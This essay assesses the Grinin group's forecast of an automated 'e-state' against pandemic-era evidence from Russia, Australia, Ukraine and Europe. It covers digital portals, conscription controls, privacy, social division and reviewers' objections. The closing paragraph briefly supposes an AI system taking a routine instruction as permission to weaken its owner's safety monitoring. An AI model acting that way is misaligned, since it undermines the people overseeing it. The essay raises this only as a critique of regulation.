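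The government also used the opportunity to expand its digital services well beyond health. In May 2020 the digital ministry and the central bank announced a pilot that let people apply for loans, mortgages and insurance through the portal. In June the ministry announced a service to verify the identity of users of online marketplaces. Companies would save the cost of checking their customers, and the state would gain access to data on their transactions. The authors had expected the state to deal with citizens more directly, but here it also became an intermediary between citizens and businesses.

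The quicker feedback that Grinin and his co-authors predicted appeared, within limits. Doctors could complain on the portal about missing bonuses for treating COVID-19 patients, and patients could report trouble getting home visits. The government was much less keen on competition for office. Three regions let candidates collect signatures through the portal, but capped electronic signatures at half the total. In the 2021 parliamentary election, officials delayed Moscow's online count for days, and five opposition candidates lost their leads when the results came in. Officials said they had needed the time to process encrypted votes, but critics suspected fraud.

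Putting so much in one place made faults more harmful. The portal sometimes became inaccessible when demand surged, for example when applications for the family payment opened. Criminals sold login details for 20 rubles each, and fraudsters took out loans in other people's names. In May 2021 some users found that someone had altered their data and registered them for the primaries of United Russia, the ruling party.

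The pandemic greatly expanded e-government in Russia and added some automated checks, but these changes do not amount to an e-state. Guzik does not report that any supervisory body closed because of the portal.

The war in Ukraine then led Russia to use the portal for more automated control. Under a law that President Putin signed in April 2023, the military can serve draft notices electronically, through a register linked to Gosuslugi accounts. Once a notice counts as served, the man may not leave the country, even if he has not read it. If he does not report within 20 days, he can also lose the right to drive, take out loans or register property. These controls are much closer to the authors' forecast than a vaccination code. The pandemic helped by bringing people onto the portal, but the motive for the new controls was military.

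### What outlasted the emergency

Governments dismantled most of the systems that the authors had called prototypes. China shut down its national travel-tracking code in December 2022 and soon stopped requiring health codes for everyday life. Britain closed its contact-tracing app in April 2023. The European Union's COVID certificate expired that June, although the World Health Organization took over the technology for a wider network of health certificates. If the pandemic had started continuous growth in SSSs, these systems should have been the first to grow.

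General-purpose systems lasted better than quarantine apps, which lost their purpose when quarantine ended. A portal that can confirm who someone is remains useful for pensions, loans, elections and conscription. The pandemic may therefore have contributed most durably to the e-state by increasing the number of people with a verified digital identity, which the authors mention far less than passes and tracking.

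The world average on the UN's E-Government Survey index rose from 0.61 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, on a scale from 0 to 1, so e-government is still spreading. But the index cannot show whether the e-state is coming, because it combines measures of online services, telecommunications and education and leaves out the number of inspectors a country employs. As Guzik notes, Russia climbed from 59th place in 2010 to 36th in 2020. It slipped to 42nd in 2022, even though its portal had taken on many new functions.

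Evidence about automated decisions gives the authors only limited support. Slavin concludes that, apart from security systems that recognise faces and objects, AI is less widespread in government than in business. Slavin also summarises a 2020 study of American agencies, which found the most uses in law enforcement, with 33, followed by health care, with 18. Most of these uses relied on simple methods, such as sorting cases into categories. The study predates today's language models, so it is a poor guide to what governments can automate now, but it does show that the authors were right to look for SSSs in law enforcement and medicine.

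Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "robodebt" scheme used averaged income data to claim money back from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing and had to disprove the debt. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The scheme began before the pandemic, so it can't show whether the pandemic accelerated the move to an e-state, but any estimate of what an e-state would save has to include the cost of such mistakes.

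Recent cases from Ukraine also show people still going to court to correct penalties they encounter through phone apps. dev.ua's *The programmer signed an admission of guilt to unblock the booking* describes a Kyiv programmer who admitted an offence in Reserve+, the app for people liable for military service, to unblock his exemption from mobilization. A court later ruled the 17,000-hryvnia fine illegal. In a case that began in June 2025, a man learned from his banking app that the state was collecting more than 56,000 hryvnias from him, and a court overturned the penalty, according to dev.ua's *Podolsk court canceled UAH 25,500 fine from CCC*. A recruitment office had imposed the fine in both cases, so the apps had changed how citizens dealt with that office without replacing it.

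Walk-in offices have not disappeared from Moscow either. Moi Documenty ("My Documents"), which runs the city's public service centres, opened its first in 2011 and had 139 by about 2024, including a large one opened in 2023. The e-state is meant to abolish supervisory bodies first, and these centres only provide services. But citizens meet officials there face to face, and Moscow, one of the world's most digitised cities, was still opening them after the pandemic.

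## Privacy, social division and who holds control

Grinin and colleagues expect automated government to be cheaper and in some ways more humane, but also to make many people unhappy. In their 2024 book, they write that the e-state will have "positive and strongly negative sides".

The first negative side is the loss of privacy. Companies and governments can track what people do and work out their desires, inclinations and habits. These used to belong to a person so completely that nobody could sell them, but now others can record and trade them, and the person loses control over who has them and for what purpose. Leaks make the problem worse because nobody can take back leaked data. Personalization, which the authors consider an important feature of the Cybernetic Revolution, also makes it worse. A service can adapt to people only if it has data about them, so the technology the authors forecast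 will need more and more personal data.

They also fear that people will become standardized and lose their individuality. They say little about how this would happen, but a system that gives or refuses permission by a fixed rule makes it hard to live in a way its designers did not foresee. This is compatible with the trend towards personalization, because a system can hold a great deal of data about one person and still apply the same rule to everybody, as Moscow's quarantine app did with the bedridden professor.

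### Workers, machines and alienation

Grinin and his co-authors compare citizens of the future e-state with factory workers in the first half of the nineteenth century, who had to adapt their bodies and minds to machines. Karl Marx described one result as alienation, in which workers' labour and its products belonged to someone else and so became foreign to them. Grinin and his co-authors add that the factory alienated workers from their own personalities. They expect people who have to adapt to automated controls to feel a similar frustration, especially because an electronic authority will seem impersonal and strange.

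Grinin and his co-authors use "alienation" in two senses. When they write that companies alienate people's habits, they mean that something inalienable has become a commodity, but the alienation from the e-state that they predict is a feeling. Either can exist without the other. A shopper may happily give a supermarket years of data in return for discounts, and a driver may be furious with a parking system that has recorded only a number plate.

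The comparison with factories is also loose. A mill worker often spent twelve hours a day at a machine, while most people deal with a speed camera or an online permit for a few minutes. But citizens can't choose another tax office the way a worker could look for another employer.

### Who would fall behind

Grinin and his co-authors use "behavioural stratification" to mean the division of society into groups according to how far people comply with automated rules. People have been used to behaving freely for decades, so when a system starts to check them, some comply and others protest or refuse. A human official might overlook many of these differences, but a system that records every refusal and grants or denies access accordingly could make them matter for years.

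Grinin and his co-authors expect many outsiders who fail to meet the e-state's demands, and more people who reject those demands. Someone without a smartphone needs help or an office with a clerk, but neither will satisfy someone who objects to surveillance.

Social ratings could also create ranks, or even castes, with unequal rights. In a footnote, the authors suggest that the growing influence of medicine could produce medical ranks, and they see signs of this in how societies already treat older people. Moscow's decision during the pandemic to block the transport cards of residents aged 65 and over is a good example, though not one the authors give.

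COVID-19 was most dangerous to older people, so it seemed logical to restrict them most. But the authors think older people are also more attached to their habits, which would make the restrictions harder to bear. In a 2020 text that they quote, Grinin and his co-authors had suggested nearly the opposite, that systems that make behaviour more predictable might appeal to older people's conservatism. If conservatism can explain both reactions, it doesn't help much in predicting how older people will respond.

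The evidence about education is better. Mesa (2023), in *Digital divide, e-government and trust in public service*, analysed a spring 2022 web survey of 3,002 Italians aged 18 to 64. More than three-quarters had used a public service online at least once, but over a third feared that digitization would make things worse for citizens. Education had more influence on who used these services than region or the other social characteristics studied. Mesa warns that people with few digital skills risk exclusion, and cites figures showing that only 46% of Italians had basic digital skills. This supports Grinin and his co-authors' fear about outsiders. The survey may understate the problem, because people who are offline could not take part. Its age limit also means it can't test the claims about older people.

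### Protests, division and trust

Grinin and his co-authors say society was already splitting, and cite as evidence protests against COVID-19 restrictions, some of them violent, and discrimination over vaccines and medical care. The protest research they cite dates from 2020, and some of it concerns a single region of India or how protesters changed their tactics. For the later conflict over compulsory vaccination, they cite only their own 2015 forecast of greater "intensity of social struggle", which they consider confirmed. That forecast covered two decades and the whole world, so almost any large protest would have confirmed it.

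Most of these protests were not about automation either, since someone who refuses a compulsory vaccine would still refuse it if the records were kept on paper. The French protests of 2021 are more relevant. On one Saturday in August, more than 200,000 people marched against a health pass that they would soon need for cafés and long-distance trains.

Survey research shows that compliance became a social dividing line. Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen ran survey experiments in 21 countries for *Discriminatory Attitudes Against Unvaccinated People During the Pandemic* (2022). They found that vaccinated people were as hostile to unvaccinated people as people commonly are to immigrants and minorities, but they found little hostility in the other direction. This is close to what Grinin and his co-authors mean by behavioural stratification, though it concerns people's attitudes to each other rather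 than the rules of an automated system.

The division also outlasted many of the restrictions. In *Historical Narratives About the COVID-19 Pandemic Are Motivationally Biased*, Sprengholz and colleagues (2023) studied how people in 11 countries remembered the pandemic. Those who identified strongly with being vaccinated or unvaccinated tended to misremember it in opposite directions. These differences will probably make it hard for people to agree about the next emergency. It is still unknown whether the division will last for decades.

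The prediction that trust in governments would decline has weaker support. At first, trust rose. Bol and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support*, found that Western Europeans surveyed just after their country's lockdown began trusted their government slightly more than those surveyed just before it. In 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in 22 countries that about 41% of people trusted their national government and about 41% did not. In late 2023 it surveyed 30 countries, and the figures were 39% and 44%. The two sets of countries differ, and inflation and war came between the surveys, so this is at most a small decline that may have little to do with COVID-19.

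Mesa found that Italians who had used the administration's digital services trusted it more. That may be because people who already trust the state are more willing to use those services. The finding is also weak evidence of how people feel when they receive an automated fine.

### New laws and the "optimum"

The authors propose "completely new laws" to regulate how technology intervenes in people's lives, especially their privacy. Korotayev repeated this proposal in HSE University's article about the paper. They do not say in that article or in the revised text what the laws should contain, such as how long an authority may keep data or when a person may demand a human decision. The European Union already had some law of this kind. Since 2018 its data protection regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal effects.

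Grinin and his co-authors expect the remaining problems to ease with time. They think SSSs will cause frustration and conflict at first, but that the systems and society's mentality will adjust to each other until the systems "reach the optimum". They don't define this optimum, and a health ministry and a person in quarantine may have very different ideas of it. Since they expect people to adjust too, protests could stop because the systems had become fairer or because people had given up.

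It is hard to see what would make the state do its share of the adjusting. Grinin and his co-authors expect the e-state to be more powerful, with fewer local bodies between it and its citizens, and say it may weaken democratic procedures. They also expect it to hear from the public more quickly, but it could still ignore complaints. Guzik points out that states have often used wars, epidemics and other crises to experiment with new ways of governing. The next crisis could therefore undo whatever balance society had reached.

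The machines in the factory analogy were adjusted to workers because workers organised and went on strike, reformers campaigned, and parliaments passed laws. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours in textile mills and appointed four inspectors to enforce the limits. Grinin and his co-authors describe an e-state with far fewer supervisory bodies, but they don't say who would inspect the systems that replace them. A privacy law without inspectors would depend on citizens discovering violations themselves.

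### Komlosy's objections and Harper's addition

Komlosy doubts that the Cybernetic Revolution must develop as the authors predict. She says parts of the 2024 book show "technological solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that technology can solve social problems. The authors reject the goal of merging people with machines, but she asks whether the long, protected and monitored life they hope for would also deprive people of their rights and freedom.

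She trusts regulation less than they do because she thinks rules often speed up a technology. She also points out that they avoid the word "capitalism" and don't say who will own things in the cybernetic age. This gap is serious because a city that rents its SSSs from a private company depends on that company in a way that a city with its own programmers does not.

Komlosy would have liked the authors to pay more attention to public resistance. They predict plenty of protest, but treat it as a painful part of a transition whose outcome is already known. Komlosy thinks popular anger at surveillance might change the course or pace of that transition. Events in Russia, the authors' own country, give her view some support. Lawmakers there dropped a bill requiring QR codes on trains and planes in December 2021, and another covering public places in January 2022, after strong public opposition.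 The government attributed the second withdrawal to the arrival of the Omicron variant, so opposition may not have been the only reason.

She is much less reliable on COVID-19 itself, which she describes as a disease "with a low mortality risk". *Digitization of Society* gives almost 6.1 million deaths by the spring of 2022. Official counts miss many people who died without a test, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in normal times. The World Health Organization put these at about 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, including indirect deaths, such as those of people who could not get treatment because hospitals were full.

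For young people the risk really was low. The COVID-19 Forecasting Team (2022) estimated in *The Lancet* that before vaccines the virus killed about 0.06% of infected people at age 30, 1% at age 60 and 20% at age 90. But the book Komlosy was reviewing is about ageing societies. Her objections to the theory don't depend on this claim and would be more persuasive without it.

Harper is more favourable, and most of the 2026 review summarises the book chapter by chapter. Harper expects an e-state to be cheaper but "(much) more controlling", and thinks its controls could cause serious conflict because people are so diverse. The review's main addition is a proposal to design systems that generate variability, though Harper doesn't explain how to build them. Harper argues that if every system favours the same behaviour, society has little margin for error when something unexpected happens. This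 gives even a government that doesn't value individuality a practical reason to tolerate it.

Both reviews appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, a journal that two of the book's three authors, Korotayev and Leonid Grinin, edit with Dmitri Bondarenko. Independent criticism of the e-state argument is hard to find. Guzik and Mesa studied related questions, but neither set out to test the argument.

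### "New feudalism" and the "World-Organism"

In *Sociopolitical Transformations*, Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Malkov (2023) describe a future society with a large elderly population, formal distinctions between age groups and an almost complete dependence on smart technology. They outline two extreme versions of it. "New feudalism" is essentially a totalitarian system with cybernetic technology. In the "World-Organism", people have highly specialized professions but face no discrimination. Digital networks coordinate collective action and let citizens govern by direct democracy. They prefer the second version because it is based on cooperation instead of competition.

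Grinin and his co-authors expect the world's path to lie somewhere between totalitarian rule and direct democracy. That is a safe prediction, since most present-day states already do. The chapter is more useful as a statement of what they want, which includes privacy, individuality and initiative.

Grinin and his co-authors think that reaching their preferred society requires a universal ideology that overcomes the divisions between faiths, nations and civilizations. Someone who rejected that ideology could have a hard time in a society that synchronizes its members' actions. Whoever ran that society's network would have enormous power over everyone else.

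### AI and the people who control it

Leonid and Anton Grinin, writing with Igor Grinin of Volgograd State Technical University, argue in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the danger of AI lies in the groups that control it. They name governments, intelligence services, large corporations and "globalists". The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had said in an interview that AI might soon eclipse the human race, which they call "technological hysteria". They believe that no non-human intelligence will ever be an independent actor. In their view, such fears hide the real danger and help technology companies raise their share prices.

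Anton Grinin and his co-authors are right to worry about concentrated power, and one of their examples is plausible. A campaign can use language models to analyse what a group of voters writes, model how the group thinks and help influence it. But they never say who the globalists are and offer no evidence that such a group acts together.

Grinin and his co-authors also overestimate how close mind-reading is. They describe a decoder that trains for up to 15 hours on the brain scans of a person listening to podcasts, then produces text that roughly matches what the person hears or imagines. They want this kind of research stopped. But the decoder's developers at the University of Texas found that it needed the person's cooperation, and that people could defeat it by thinking about something else.

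Marx and Engels wrote that the factory worker became an appendage of the machine, and the three Grinins ask in the article whether specialists will now become a supplement to AI.

Their proposed limits are much more specific than the new laws proposed in the pandemic paper. They want transparent algorithms, less monopoly, and restrictions on using copyrighted works and other human-made data for training. They also want safety rules like those for chemicals and medicines. They think governments should start with tight limits on what AI can do, because it is easier to relax limits later than to impose them on a technology already in wide use. They consider the AI company Anthropic's safety policy a first step, but think serious changes in the law must follow.

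Grinin and colleagues also recognise that limits on AI can strengthen the government that enforces them. They mention a planned Chinese rule against AI trained on data with more than 5% "illegal and harmful" content, a category that includes whatever the state's internet censors block. They ask how to limit AI without giving governments more power, but they have no answer.

In the authors' own theory, the defining machines of the age work with little or no human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always remains its owner's tool. Suppose an AI system treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken its owner's safety monitoring. That would be far from machines enslaving humanity, but rules that only restrain the owners of AI would not prevent it.
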